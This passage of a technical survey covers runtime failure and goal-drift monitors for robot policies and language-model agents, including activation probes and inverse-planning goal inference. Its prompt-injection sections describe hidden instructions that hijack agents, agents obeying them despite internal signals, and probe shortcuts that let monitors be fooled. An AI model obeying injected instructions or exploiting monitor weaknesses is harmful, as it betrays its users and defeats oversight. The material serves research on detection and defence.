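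The idea came from plotting the internal features of π0-FAST, a VLA that outputs its movements as tokens, on the ten long tasks of LIBERO-10. Features from failing runs on different tasks gathered in the same region, which the paper calls the "failure zone". In one example, the features entered this region when the robot dropped a pot.

SAFE takes the feature vector eₜ from the VLA's last layer at each step. In its simpler version, a small network g turns each vector into a number, a sigmoid σ squeezes that number to between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total:

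sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

For a successful run, training minimises the sum of sₜ over all steps. For a failed run, it minimises the sum of t − sₜ, which pushes every term in the running total towards 1, including those from before anything went wrong. A second version replaces the running total with an LSTM. Both versions use a time-varying conformal band, like FAIL-Detect's, calibrated on successful runs of the training tasks.

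The simulated tests covered three VLAs on the LIBERO-10 benchmark and a variant of one of them on SimplerEnv. Across these tests, the simpler version of SAFE averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on unseen tasks. The best baseline, which measured distances to stored features of successful and failed runs, averaged 0.74. On a real robot arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, SAFE's AUROC was 0.87 on tasks it had trained on and 0.64 on unseen ones.

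Because of the equal numbers, a detector cannot do well on the real-robot test just by recognising which tasks are difficult. The 0.87 suggests that SAFE learned to tell good runs from bad ones on familiar tasks, but the drop to 0.64 shows that much of this ability did not transfer. The false-alarm guarantee didn't fully transfer either, since the false-alarm rate on unseen tasks stayed close to the target in two of the five test settings and exceeded it in the other three.

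*SAFE* also gives an explanation of the failure zone. When π0-FAST failed on LIBERO-10, its actions usually became unstable and the arm moved into odd positions, often out of the camera's view. OpenVLA tended to freeze or shake, and its failures formed several small clusters. On the real robot, where failures were more varied, the plot showed no clear separation. The zone therefore seems to reflect particular kinds of breakdown, and a robot that smoothly shelves the blue cup shows none of them.

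Run length is less of a concern here than in the PushT test, because the AUROC comparison cuts all LIBERO runs of a task to the length of the shortest one.

In one setting, however, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after only one timestep. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the score must have depended mainly on the task or the starting scene. Such an early prediction of failure can be useful, but it isn't evidence that the robot has stopped following the demonstrator's intent.

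Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, examined what features reveal before a run begins. Their method needs no failures and compares the policy's features directly with those of its training demonstrations. If z is the processed feature vector of the new scene and Z contains those of the demonstrations, the score is

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z)

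where k measures similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, K holds the similarities between demonstrations, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The score is close to 1 if no demonstration resembles the scene and close to 0 if one matches it.

Keller and colleagues tested the score on SmolVLA, a smaller VLA. Across the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, those with higher scores tended to have lower success rates (rank correlation of magnitude 0.77). The number of training demonstrations for each task predicted success rate at least as well (magnitude 0.82). Within a task, two versions of the score separated failures from successes with AUROCs of only 0.57 and 0.61, partly because repeated runs from the same start often ended differently, which no score computed in advance could predict.

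The score also rose for harmless changes in wording. When Keller and colleagues paraphrased the instructions, both versions distinguished the new wording from the original with an AUROC of at least 0.99. A paraphrase means the same thing as the original, so using features instead of images still leaves a problem like that of the green towel.

### Finding the failure within a run

SAFE's training labels every step of a failed run as a failure. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, the good grasp gets the same label as the miss. One remedy is to label individual steps, as *FailureSpot* (2026) does, but this takes much more work.

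Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, keep the single label per run and let the detector find the bad steps. An LSTM reads the VLA's features, averaged over short windows, and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The first loss compares a failed run with a successful one:

max(0, m₁ − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run)

This requires the worst moment of the failed run to score higher than the worst moment of the successful one, by a margin m₁. The worst moment can come at any point in the failed run, and the rest of that run can score low. The comparison is demanding because a successful run may include a hesitation or an awkward pose from which the robot recovers.

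The second loss works within each failed run. It takes the step where the score rises most sharply as the estimated onset of the failure and then applies

max(0, m₂ − average score from the onset on + average score before it)

The estimate means little at the start of training, so training adds the second loss only after 50 passes through the data. Most of the benefit comes from the first loss. On LIBERO-10 with OpenVLA, balanced accuracy was 0.825 with the first loss alone, 0.579 with the second alone and 0.843 with both.

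Park and colleagues tested OpenVLA and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on LIBERO-10. They tested π0.5 on a second simulated benchmark, VLABench, and on a real arm with four cube tasks and four kitchen tasks. Of the 320 runs on the real arm, 120 failed, all without anyone interfering. In simulation, they trained each detector on 210 runs from seven tasks and held out three other tasks as unseen. On the real arm, they trained it on 72 runs from three tasks in each group, leaving one task per group unseen. The table gives balanced accuracy on unseen tasks for their detector, the simpler version of SAFE, and a version of logpZO that models the features of both successful and failed runs.

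| Policy and test | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE | logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.834 | 0.775 | 0.545 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.892 | 0.801 | 0.681 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.713 | 0.641 | 0.674 |
| π0.5, real cubes | 0.914 | 0.797 | 0.660 |
| π0.5, real kitchen | 0.972 | 0.878 | 0.837 |

Hide-and-Seek leads in every row, although a simple nearest-neighbour method came close on VLABench, at 0.704. The real-robot figures come from only 40 test runs of one unseen task at a time, averaged over three splits. SAFE scored slightly higher than Hide-and-Seek on the cube tasks it had trained on, at 0.992 against 0.966, so Hide-and-Seek's advantage is in transferring to new tasks.

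Its alarms were also better timed. With OpenVLA on unseen tasks, they came on average 2% of the run's length before the failure began, while SAFE's came 27% after. GPT-5.2 marked the onsets from video, and four researchers agreed with 91% of its marks. The researchers saw each mark before judging it and could overlook small differences, so the true precision may be lower. Still, the marked onsets came on average 40% of the way through OpenVLA's failed runs, and alarms that close to them are hard to explain by elapsed time alone.

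The score can help choose actions as well as stop them. When Park and colleagues sampled several action chunks from π0 at each decision and executed the one with the lowest failure score, success on LIBERO-10 rose from 83.4% to 87.4%.

### Intent or the look of failure

These detectors learn to recognize whatever is labeled as a failure in their training data. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* marks the start of a failure at an obvious mistake or at a stall that calls for intervention. *FailureSpot* labels a step as a failure when the robot stops making meaningful progress, and explicitly includes actions inconsistent with the intended task. The second definition covers the blue cup example, but a detector will learn little about such cases if nearly all the failed runs in its training data show drops and stalls.

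Most of the examples that Park and colleagues illustrate are of that kind. Robots lose their grip on a moka pot, get stuck after placing a mug or drift away from the table. In one run, the robot grasps the wrong object, then drops it and stalls. The drop or the stall could have triggered the alarm, so the alarm doesn't show that the detector responded to the wrong choice.

There is better evidence that PrObe learned something about intent. Its input includes the demonstrations, and its test tasks allow a policy to perform the wrong action competently, such as closing the wrong drawer or putting the mug into the wrong bowl. After training on failures that were deliberately induced, it also detected failures that policies made on their own, so it can't have learned only to recognize signs of the interference. But the results pool all types of error, so a high score on dropped mugs could hide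 a low score on wrong bowls.

The mug task gives a rough idea of how much the demonstrations contribute. Only the demonstrations show which bowl is the target, so the LSTM baseline, which doesn't receive them, can't recognise a wrong bowl. Its AUROC, averaged over the three policies, was still 0.69, compared with 0.76 for the transformer that also reads the demonstrations and 0.79 for PrObe. A detector with no information about the target therefore achieved about two thirds of PrObe's advantage over chance. The remaining third may reflect intent, but it may also reflect differences in features and architecture.

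A cleaner test would keep the robot's motion fixed and change only the demonstrations, much as I-FailSense does with written instructions. It could use one recording of the robot putting the mug into the left bowl and another of it using the right bowl, and pair each recording with demonstrations for the left bowl and then for the right. This gives two correct pairs and two wrong ones. A detector that ignores the demonstrations would give each recording the same score both times, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5, even if it were good at spotting dropped mugs. None of the three main papers reports such a test.

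The same trick could supply training data, because pairing any successful run with demonstrations of a different target turns it into a wrong-goal run without interfering with the robot. Labelling the frames would take more thought, since the arm may move the same way towards either bowl for the first second or two.

Even with such data, a detector that depends on the policy's features can inherit the policy's mistakes. If the red cup stood on the left in every demonstration, the policy's task embedding may record only the cup's position. If the robot then takes a blue cup from the left, its action matches the embedding, and PrObe has no record of the colour to compare it with. If the embedding does record the colour but the part of the network that chooses the movement ignores it, a detector could still find the mismatch.

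## Linear probes on activations

A linear probe is about the simplest way to read a network's internal activations. It takes the vector z of activations at one layer, multiplies each entry by a weight, and adds up the results with a constant:

φ(z) = w·z + b

We fit w and b on recorded examples so that φ(z) is close to each example's known label, without changing the network. For a yes-or-no label, a sigmoid turns the output into a probability.

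A linear probe takes almost no compute to run. Because a linear function can compute little on its own, an accurate probe suggests that the information was already in the activations in a simple form. Researchers who build monitors this way claim that they can use one such readout to tell whether a run is on course, for both robot arms and language-model agents. But they train their probes on quite different labels, and what an alarm means depends on the label.

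### Time remaining as the label

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, fitted a probe to π0.5 using only successful runs. They labelled step t of a run lasting T steps with the share of time remaining:

ζₜ = 1 − t/T

The label falls from 1 to 0 and needs no human annotator. At run time, the monitor compares the probe's estimate with the value expected at that moment. If μ is the average length of a successful run, the score is

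sₜ = φ(zₜ) − (1 − t/μ)

A positive score means that the robot is behind schedule. The monitor ignores a robot that is ahead.

Suppose shelving the red cup takes μ = 200 steps on average and the alarm threshold λ is 0.15. At step 60 the probe correctly reads 0.70. The robot then drops the cup and searches for it, and the reading stays at 0.70. By step 80 the expected value is 0.60, so the score is 0.10, too low for an alarm. At step 90 the expected value is 0.55 and the score reaches the threshold, 30 steps after the drop. In general, if a robot is on schedule and then stops making progress, its score reaches the threshold λμ steps later.

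A slow robot that will succeed after 300 steps also reaches the threshold at step 90, because even a perfect probe would output 1 − 90/300 = 0.70 then.

### How well the progress probe works

The simulated tests used six VLABench tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted the probe to 300 successful demonstrations and tested it on 600 runs of the policy, half of them failures. They ranked whole runs by their highest score and also ranked individual steps, counting every step after a hand-marked onset of failure as bad. To test transfer, they trained the probe on three tasks and tested it on the other three, in all 20 possible splits. The table gives AUROC in simulation.

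| Monitor | Trained on failures? | Milliseconds per step | Whole runs | Whole runs, unseen tasks | Single steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | no | 0.026 | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.788 |
| SAFE, simpler version | yes | 0.12 | 0.930 | 0.896 | 0.894 |
| SAFE, LSTM version | yes | 0.18 | 0.923 | 0.859 | 0.851 |
| FAIL-Detect on policy features | no | 0.17 | 0.904 | 0.634 | 0.888 |
| FAIL-Detect on camera images | no | 7.3 | 0.881 | 0.667 | 0.857 |
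| FIPER, observation score | no | 0.25 | 0.874 | 0.661 | 0.850 |
| FIPER, action score | no | 1.1 | 0.793 | 0.843 | 0.790 |
| STAC | no | 0.40 | 0.477 | 0.482 | 0.442 |

The probe's main advantage is that it transfers to new tasks without needing failure data. On unseen tasks, FAIL-Detect's feature score fell from 0.904 to 0.634, presumably because everything about a new task registers as unfamiliar, while the probe stayed at 0.900. The activations seem to represent being nearly finished in a similar way across tasks. However, computing the probe's score still requires μ, so someone has to know how long the new task should take. The probe is also very fast. Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter model that estimates progress from video, reached 0.922 after fine-tuning on successes and failures but took about 20,000 times as long per step.

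The probe is much weaker at identifying the bad steps within a run, and only STAC scored lower on this. One possible reason, seen in the worked example, is that the robot is not yet late just after a failure. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the probe had caught no failures a quarter of the way through the episode, 19% halfway through and 64% by the end, compared with 77% by the end for the simpler version of SAFE.

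The score also includes a term, t/μ, that rises with time whatever the activations contain, like the clock that did so well on PushT. The comparison has no clock baseline, so it doesn't show how much this term contributes.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also fitted the same kind of probe to PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0.5 is built. The probe's AUROC was 0.88 on PaliGemma and 0.93 on π0.5 in the same test. PaliGemma was not trained to move a robot, so its activations are unlikely to contain the arm's plan. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from the scene and the elapsed time, though training on robot actions helps.

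Bhardwaj and colleagues ran six tasks on a real arm, with 10 successes and 10 failures each. They report an average AUROC of 0.78 for the probe on single steps, the highest of any monitor. But the probe's six per-task figures average 0.72, and those for FAIL-Detect's feature score average 0.76, not the reported 0.69. This makes the probe's lead on familiar tasks doubtful. On unseen tasks, the reported averages match the per-task figures, and the probe leads by 0.81 to 0.69.

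The 0.72 includes a score of 0.26 for pouring coffee beans into a bowl, which is far worse than chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations much. The arm can apparently complete a normal pouring motion even when the beans miss the bowl. Oddly, the probe scored 0.84 on the same task when its training data excluded that task. With only 20 runs per task, neither figure is reliable.

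### Progress in written reasoning

Language models carry similar information about how much they have left to write. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to Llama-3.1-8B as it solved school mathematics problems. The probe predicted the number of remaining tokens with an average error of 37, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. In another model, the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", as one would expect if it had found a mistake to fix. However, the probe may have just learned a large weight for that word.

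Predicting the share of the work already done is harder. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) divided reasoning traces into ten equal parts and trained probes to tell which part a token came from. The best probe was right 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but only 21% on traces longer than those in its training data. They warn that the probe may partly detect a token's position rather than real progress. Neither paper tested its probe on a model that had strayed from its task.

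### TaskTracker and changes of task

Monitors for language-model agents usually look for a change of task instead. The best-studied cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document, email or web page that the model reads while working for someone else. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, introduced a detector for this called TaskTracker:

1. Give the model only the user's task, ask it to list the requests it is about to carry out, and record the activations at the last token before it answers.
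2. Do the same with the user's task and the outside text together.
3. Subtract the first activations from the second.
4. Apply a linear probe to the difference to estimate the probability that the text contained another task.

The subtraction makes the user's own task the reference point, so one probe can serve many tasks.

Abdelnabi and colleagues built more than 500,000 examples by pairing questions with paragraphs and inserting an extra task into some of the paragraphs. The extra tasks in the training data were harmless, while those in the test data included malicious requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A linear probe on a suitable layer detected the inserted tasks with an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all six models, which had between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters. AUROC was still 0.997 at a later layer of one model when the clean paragraphs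 contained the same questions phrased as ordinary prose, so the probe was doing more than detecting a question in the text.

The probe learned to detect the injected text, whether or not the model obeyed it. Abdelnabi and colleagues checked this with a non-linear version of TaskTracker that measures the distance between the two sets of activations. The distances were comparable when the model carried out the injected task and when it did not. An alarm therefore shows that the model has read an instruction from someone other than the user, but not that its goal has drifted.

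One test by Abdelnabi and colleagues suggests that the activations depend on how the model treats an instruction. They asked a model to summarise chat logs, which are full of requests, and told it more and more firmly not to follow those requests. The average distance fell from 1.15 to 0.54, about the level for clean text. They leave open what the activations capture.

### What injection probes learn

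*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu et al., 2026) extended the idea to agents that take many steps. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, office, Slack and travel tasks and attackers plant instructions in the data. The probes read the activations just before the agent responds, without TaskTracker's subtraction. Across eight models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979 on applications, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from the probes' training data.

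Such scores are less impressive than they look. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on this kind of test using only seven numbers for the position in the conversation and the length of the text, and no data from the model. This works because injections in AgentDojo arrive at predictable moments and usually make a tool's output longer. Testing on new applications doesn't expose this shortcut, because it works there too.

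Kale and Vishwanath paired each attack with a clean twin, the same moment of the same task without the injection. Probes trained in the usual way, on the applications used in the test, flagged a median of 80% of these twins. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding such cases to the training data and using a more strongly regularised classifier reduced these false positive rates to 17% and 11%. TaskTracker is less exposed to the problem of position because it compares two versions of the same conversation.

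A probe that reads screenshots can take a similar shortcut. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) trained a probe to recognise web pages carrying a malicious banner. It reached an AUC of 0.998, but scored 0.489, about chance, when it had to distinguish those banners from identical-looking ones filled with gibberish. The second test had only 20 of each, so it can't rule out some sensitivity to meaning, but the probe evidently relied mostly on whether a banner was present.

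Probes with these faults can still be useful, because a false alarm may do little harm. Dong and colleagues used theirs to decide when to insert a short warning into the agent's reasoning. For one model, the attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9%. Inserting the warning at every step worked about as well against attacks, but the agent completed only 54% of ordinary tasks, compared with 69% when the probe triggered it.

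### Whether the agent acts on what a probe can read

Agents can follow an injection even when their activations clearly reveal it, which Dong and colleagues call a knowledge–action gap. In some cases the risk never appeared in the model's written reasoning, and in others it did but the agent went ahead anyway.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure such a gap. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through a 9 × 9 grid in which it had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. Probes on the activations estimated the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together they give a probability q(s) for each possible state s. Okcu and colleagues also inferred from the model's choices how much it valued each state. If v(s, a) is the value of the state that action a leads to,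 the gap for the action a actually taken is

R = max over a′ of E[v(s, a′)] − E[v(s, a)]

where E averages over states according to q. Suppose q gives 0.8 to a state in which moving right is worth 1 and moving left 0, and 0.2 to a state in which the values are reversed. Moving right has an expected value of 0.8 and moving left 0.2. An agent that moves left has a gap of 0.6, because it has acted against what the probes read from its activations.

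Over 3,194 decisions, the agent's actions were more consistent with the decoded state after the model had reasoned, with an average gap of 0.268 compared with 0.467 when it had to answer at once. However, the probes' accuracy fell after reasoning, from 34.8% to 13.1% on the agent's exact position and from 100% to 89.5% on whether it held the key.

The size of the gap depends on the inferred values, which are rough. They predicted only 29.2% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. The gap may have shrunk partly because the inferred values fit the model's actions better after reasoning.

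Other results from the same paper don't depend on those values. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. They also tried to change the model's choice by editing the activations that showed how settled it was. Pushing the activations towards a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push. Adding a sentence to the model's reasoning stating that another action was correct changed the choice in at least 62% of cases, even when the model was already confident. A different edit might have worked, but the experiment shows that being able to read how settled a choice is from activations doesn't guarantee that editing them will change it.

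Whether a direction in the activations affects a model's behavior can depend on the layer. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found a direction in the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B that separates instructions from text the model should treat as data. In a simple choice between two tools, swapping the component along this direction at layers 18 to 22 changed the model's choice in 82% to 98% of cases. Swapping it at layers 8 to 16 never changed the choice, although probes could already read the distinction before layer 18.

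Yu and colleagues also applied the direction to 192 AgentDojo runs, in half of which the agent had obeyed the attacker. At the best layer, it separated obedient runs from resistant ones with an AUROC of 0.835. This test is closer to detecting a change of goal than TaskTracker's is, because every run contained an attack and only the agent's response differed. BASIS, a method summarised in *DriftNet* (2026), similarly trains its probes to distinguish inputs that the model would resist from inputs that would succeed against it.

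### Progress towards the wrong goal

A progress probe may miss an agent that is pursuing the wrong goal, because it may register progress towards that goal as normal progress. A robot that mistakenly shelves the blue cup still reaches, grasps, lifts and places at the usual times. If the probe mainly tracks those stages, its reading falls from 1 to 0 on schedule and the score stays near zero throughout. The PaliGemma result makes this more plausible, since much of the signal is available without any information about what the arm is about to do. However, π0.5 also receives the instruction, so its activations could in principle differ when the robot handles the wrong cup.

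None of these experiments tests the objection. Bhardwaj and colleagues divide runs into successes and failures and don't report separately on runs in which the robot competently did something else. The injection experiments do include agents that competently carried out an attacker's task, and Kale and Vishwanath's improved probe flagged 95% of the successful attacks in familiar applications. But the probe detects the injected text, which is absent when a robot misunderstands three demonstrations or a coding agent misreads its instructions.

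The progress probe may do better on the cleared table, but only because the robot takes longer than expected. Suppose the robot shelves the red cup in the usual 200 steps and then starts on the plates. At step 240 the expected value is 1 − 240/200 = −0.20, so even if the probe still reads 0, the score is 0.20 and the alarm sounds. A simple time limit would also catch this, and neither method would detect a robot that moved one plate quickly.

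*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) points out a different limitation of TaskTracker. Its only reference for what the agent should do is the given task, so any constraint missing from the user's instruction is also missing from the comparison.

The progress probe has not been tested on runs where the robot competently pursues the wrong goal. This test would be easy to run on π0.5, because Jiang and colleagues got it to pick up the wrong object in most trials just by changing the instruction. If the probe's score stayed near zero on those runs, a monitor would need to read the target as well as the progress. Other researchers have used probes to recover the instructed target from robot policies, but this helps only if the monitor can compare that target with the object the arm is reaching for.

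## Inferring the goal behind the behaviour

Goal inference estimates what a robot is trying to do by assigning a probability to each goal on a list. A progress probe can show that the robot is behind schedule, and a failure detector can show that a run resembles earlier failures, but neither shows the robot's goal.

The case for this approach is that a monitor has to determine both what the agent is now trying to do and whether the person meant it, and explicit goal hypotheses let it do both. A monitor that watches for clumsy or unfamiliar motion would not flag a smooth reach for the blue cup. A goal-inference monitor would treat the same reach as strong evidence of a problem, because a robot that was after the red cup would be unlikely to move that way. Its alarm also identifies the suspected goal, which a person can check. A language model can rate a run against its instruction without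 listing any goals, but few of the monitors described so far could identify the goal behind an alarm.

Goal inference requires someone to supply a list of goals and a model of how an agent would act on each. Researchers were working on both problems long before VLAs existed.

### From behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that explains a given behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or action, and searches for the policy that collects the most reward. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and derives three algorithms for choosing among them. One of these algorithms needs only a finite set of recorded runs.

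Far too many reward functions usually fit the observed behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. Ng and Russell therefore added heuristics that favour reward functions under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

Real behaviour is rarely optimal, however. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single best path with a probability for every path. When actions have predictable effects, this probability is

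P(path | R) ∝ exp(R(path))

where R(path) is the total reward along the path. Two paths with the same reward are equally probable, and a slightly worse path is slightly less probable instead of impossible.

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method for navigation and driving, and used it to infer destinations from partial journeys. In related work, they used a method called PROCAB to learn the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers from more than 100,000 miles of driving. They then predicted the next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a trip in progress. The last task is close to what a runtime monitor does, since the program has to estimate where the car is heading before it arrives.

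### Noisily rational agents

A monitor for the cup task doesn't need a complete reward function. It only has to distinguish a handful of goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, modelled how people do this when they watch someone move. Their model assumes that an agent usually chooses good actions for its goal, but not always:

P(a | s, g) = exp(βQ_g(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(βQ_g(s, a′))

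Here Q_g(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s for an agent with goal g. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, every step carries a penalty until the agent reaches its goal, so Q_g is minus the expected total penalty for the rest of the journey. β controls how reliably the agent picks the better action. When β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always chooses the best action.

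Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities into a posterior, the probability of each goal given the actions so far:

P(g | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) · P(a₁ | s₁, g) · … · P(aₜ | sₜ, g)

The prior P(g) is the probability of the goal before the agent has done anything.

### A likelihood-ratio monitor

To turn the posterior into an alarm, let g* be the intended goal and compare it with its best rival:

sₜ = max over g ≠ g* of { log [P(g)/P(g*)] + Σᵢ log [P(aᵢ | sᵢ, g)/P(aᵢ | sᵢ, g*)] }

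The score sums the evidence from each action. An action that is equally likely under both goals adds nothing, and one that is more likely under the rival goal raises the score.

In the cup example, suppose the prior is 0.9 for the red cup and 0.1 for the blue one, and each observed action is twice as likely if the robot's goal is the blue cup than if it is the red one. After n actions, the odds of blue against red are 2ⁿ/9. Four actions give odds of 16 to 9, so the posterior for blue is 16/25, or 0.64. It reaches 0.93 after seven actions and 0.97 after eight, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.95 raises an alarm on the eighth action.

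The factor of two depends on β. If the arm can move towards either cup at each step, and moving towards the wrong one is one unit worse, the factor is e^β. A β of 0.69 gives 2. A more precise robot with β = 2 gives 7.4, and the posterior for blue passes 0.95 after only three actions. Greater skill therefore makes a wrong goal easier to detect with this method, though it makes a wrong-goal run harder to detect with monitors that look for signs of trouble.

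The same model also limits false alarms. When the robot really is after the red cup, the expected ratio at each step is

Σ_a P(a | s, red) · P(a | s, blue)/P(a | s, red) = Σ_a P(a | s, blue) = 1

so the running product of the ratios also has an expected value of 1. A standard result called Ville's inequality says that such a product has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. A posterior of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, and since the prior odds were 1 to 9, the product has to reach 171. At most 0.6% of correct runs would ever set off the alarm. With several rivals, the bounds add up.

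Unlike conformal calibration, this bound needs no held-out runs, but it holds only if the model of the robot is accurate. For example, if the robot often swings left before reaching right, the monitor will count each swing as evidence that the robot is reaching for the blue cup. Developers who doubt the model can use conformal calibration instead.

No threshold can distinguish two goals while the path to both is the same. If the cups stand side by side at the far end of the table, the ratio stays at 1 for most of the reach, so the monitor may have only the last few centimetres in which to react.

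In the cleared-table example, "shelve the red cup" and "clear the table" also predict the same actions until the red cup is on the shelf. A robot pursuing the intended goal would then stop, so a reach for a plate is improbable under that goal and the ratio rises sharply. This monitor can flag a run that a success checker would pass, as long as "clear the table" is on its list of goals.

### When the goal changes during a run

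Inverse reinforcement learning typically assumes that one unchanging policy and one reward function describe the agent, as AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains. Goal drift breaks that assumption, and a monitor that relies on the assumption can react very late.

The robot might make 20 moves that each favour the red cup by a factor of two, then change course and make moves that favour the blue cup by the same factor. With the prior above and the assumption that the goal is fixed, the 20 early moves count against the blue cup throughout the run, so it doesn't become the more probable goal until 24 moves after the change.

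In Baker and colleagues' preferred model, the agent instead has a small probability of changing its goal after each action. If the robot in the example has a 2% chance of switching cups after each action, the posterior for blue never falls much below 2%, however long the robot heads for the red cup. Once the robot turns towards the blue cup, blue takes five moves to overtake red, reaching a posterior of 0.65. A higher switching probability would shorten the delay further but make the monitor more sensitive to a few stray moves.

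Baker and colleagues compared such models with human judgement. Sixteen people watched a dot move across a grid with three marked goals and a wall and, whenever the animation paused, rated how likely each goal was. Before the dot had passed the wall, people gave two of the goals similar ratings because the shortest route to both was the same. Their ratings also reflected what the dot could have done but didn't. When the wall had a gap and the dot went around the wall instead, they rated the goal just behind the wall as less likely, because an agent heading there would have taken the shortcut.

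The changing-goal model's correlation with the ratings was 0.97, compared with 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal. When a second group saw a whole path and judged the agent's goal at an earlier point, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.57. A simple rule based only on the latest move did nearly as well as the changing-goal model, at 0.96 and 0.91. In the first experiment, the rule's largest errors came when the latest move fitted two goals but the route so far favoured one of them.

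These results support the model as an account of how people interpret behaviour. They don't measure the model's accuracy on a real agent, because the dots followed paths the experimenters had drawn.

### Using a planner to score goals

The formulas above require Q_g for every goal, which is hard to compute when a task involves many objects. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, obtained the likelihoods from an ordinary planner, a program that finds a cheap sequence of actions leading to a goal. For each goal G and observed sequence of actions O, their method works as follows:

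1. Ask the planner for the cheapest plan that reaches G and includes O.
2. Ask it for the cheapest plan that reaches G and does not include O.
3. Subtract the second cost from the first to get Δ.
4. Set P(O | G) = 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)) and apply Bayes' rule.

If the observed actions add a lot to the cost of reaching G, Δ is large and the likelihood is low. If reaching G without them would cost more, Δ is negative and the likelihood is above one half.

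In one example, an agent wanders across an 11 × 11 grid towards one of six goals. Straight moves cost 1 and diagonal moves √2. After six steps, reaching goal A costs 11.24 if the plan includes the observed moves and 8.07 if it doesn't, so Δ is 3.17. For goal C, Δ is 0.83. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C. After step 11, only E, the true goal, remains likely. Ramírez and Geffner's earlier method kept a goal only if the observed moves fitted an optimal plan for it, so it would have eliminated all six goals here. A monitor using that rule would reject the intended goal after a single suboptimal move.

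The method uses only the lowest-cost plan that includes O and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't, which can distort the likelihood. If four plans for a goal have the same cost and only one includes O, the method gives O a probability of 1/2. Ziebart and colleagues' formula, which counts every path, would give 1/4.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six sets of problems. In one, the goal was to stack six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With an optimal planner, the true goal always ranked first or tied for first. An average of six goals shared the top rank when 10% of the actions were visible, and an average of 1.13 did when all of them were.

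However, each of these problems took at least 20 minutes on the hardware of the time, because 20 goals require 40 plans. A quicker planner took 53 seconds, but after half of the actions it ranked the true goal at the top in only 54% of problems. On network-intrusion problems with 15 possible goals, the quicker planner took four to six seconds and always included the true goal among the top-ranked ones. A monitor for a robot arm can't wait that long after each movement, but a monitor for an agent that runs one command a minute might be able to.

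### GRAIL

Planners also treat any departure from the optimal plan as chance, but many agents have habits. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who can walk to the grocery by going north then east, or east then north. Both routes take the same time, but this person always goes north first, through a park. One morning the person sets off east. A recogniser that uses only distances rates the grocery and the workplace as equally likely destinations, while one that also uses the habit rates the workplace as more likely.

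GRAIL learns such habits from demonstrations, which need not be optimal. It trains a separate imitation policy π_g for each candidate goal and then scores a new run by how closely each policy would have reproduced its actions:

S_g = −(1/T) Σₜ ‖π_g(sₜ) − aₜ‖²

The goal with the highest score wins. Scoring takes only one pass through each network and no planning.

Elhadad and colleagues tested behaviour cloning and two other kinds of imitation learning, GAIL and AIRL. GAIL trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations, and AIRL does something similar while also learning a reward function. The researchers ran the tests in MiniGrid, a 9 × 9 grid with an obstacle and up to six goals, and in PandaReach, a simulated robot arm with four possible targets.

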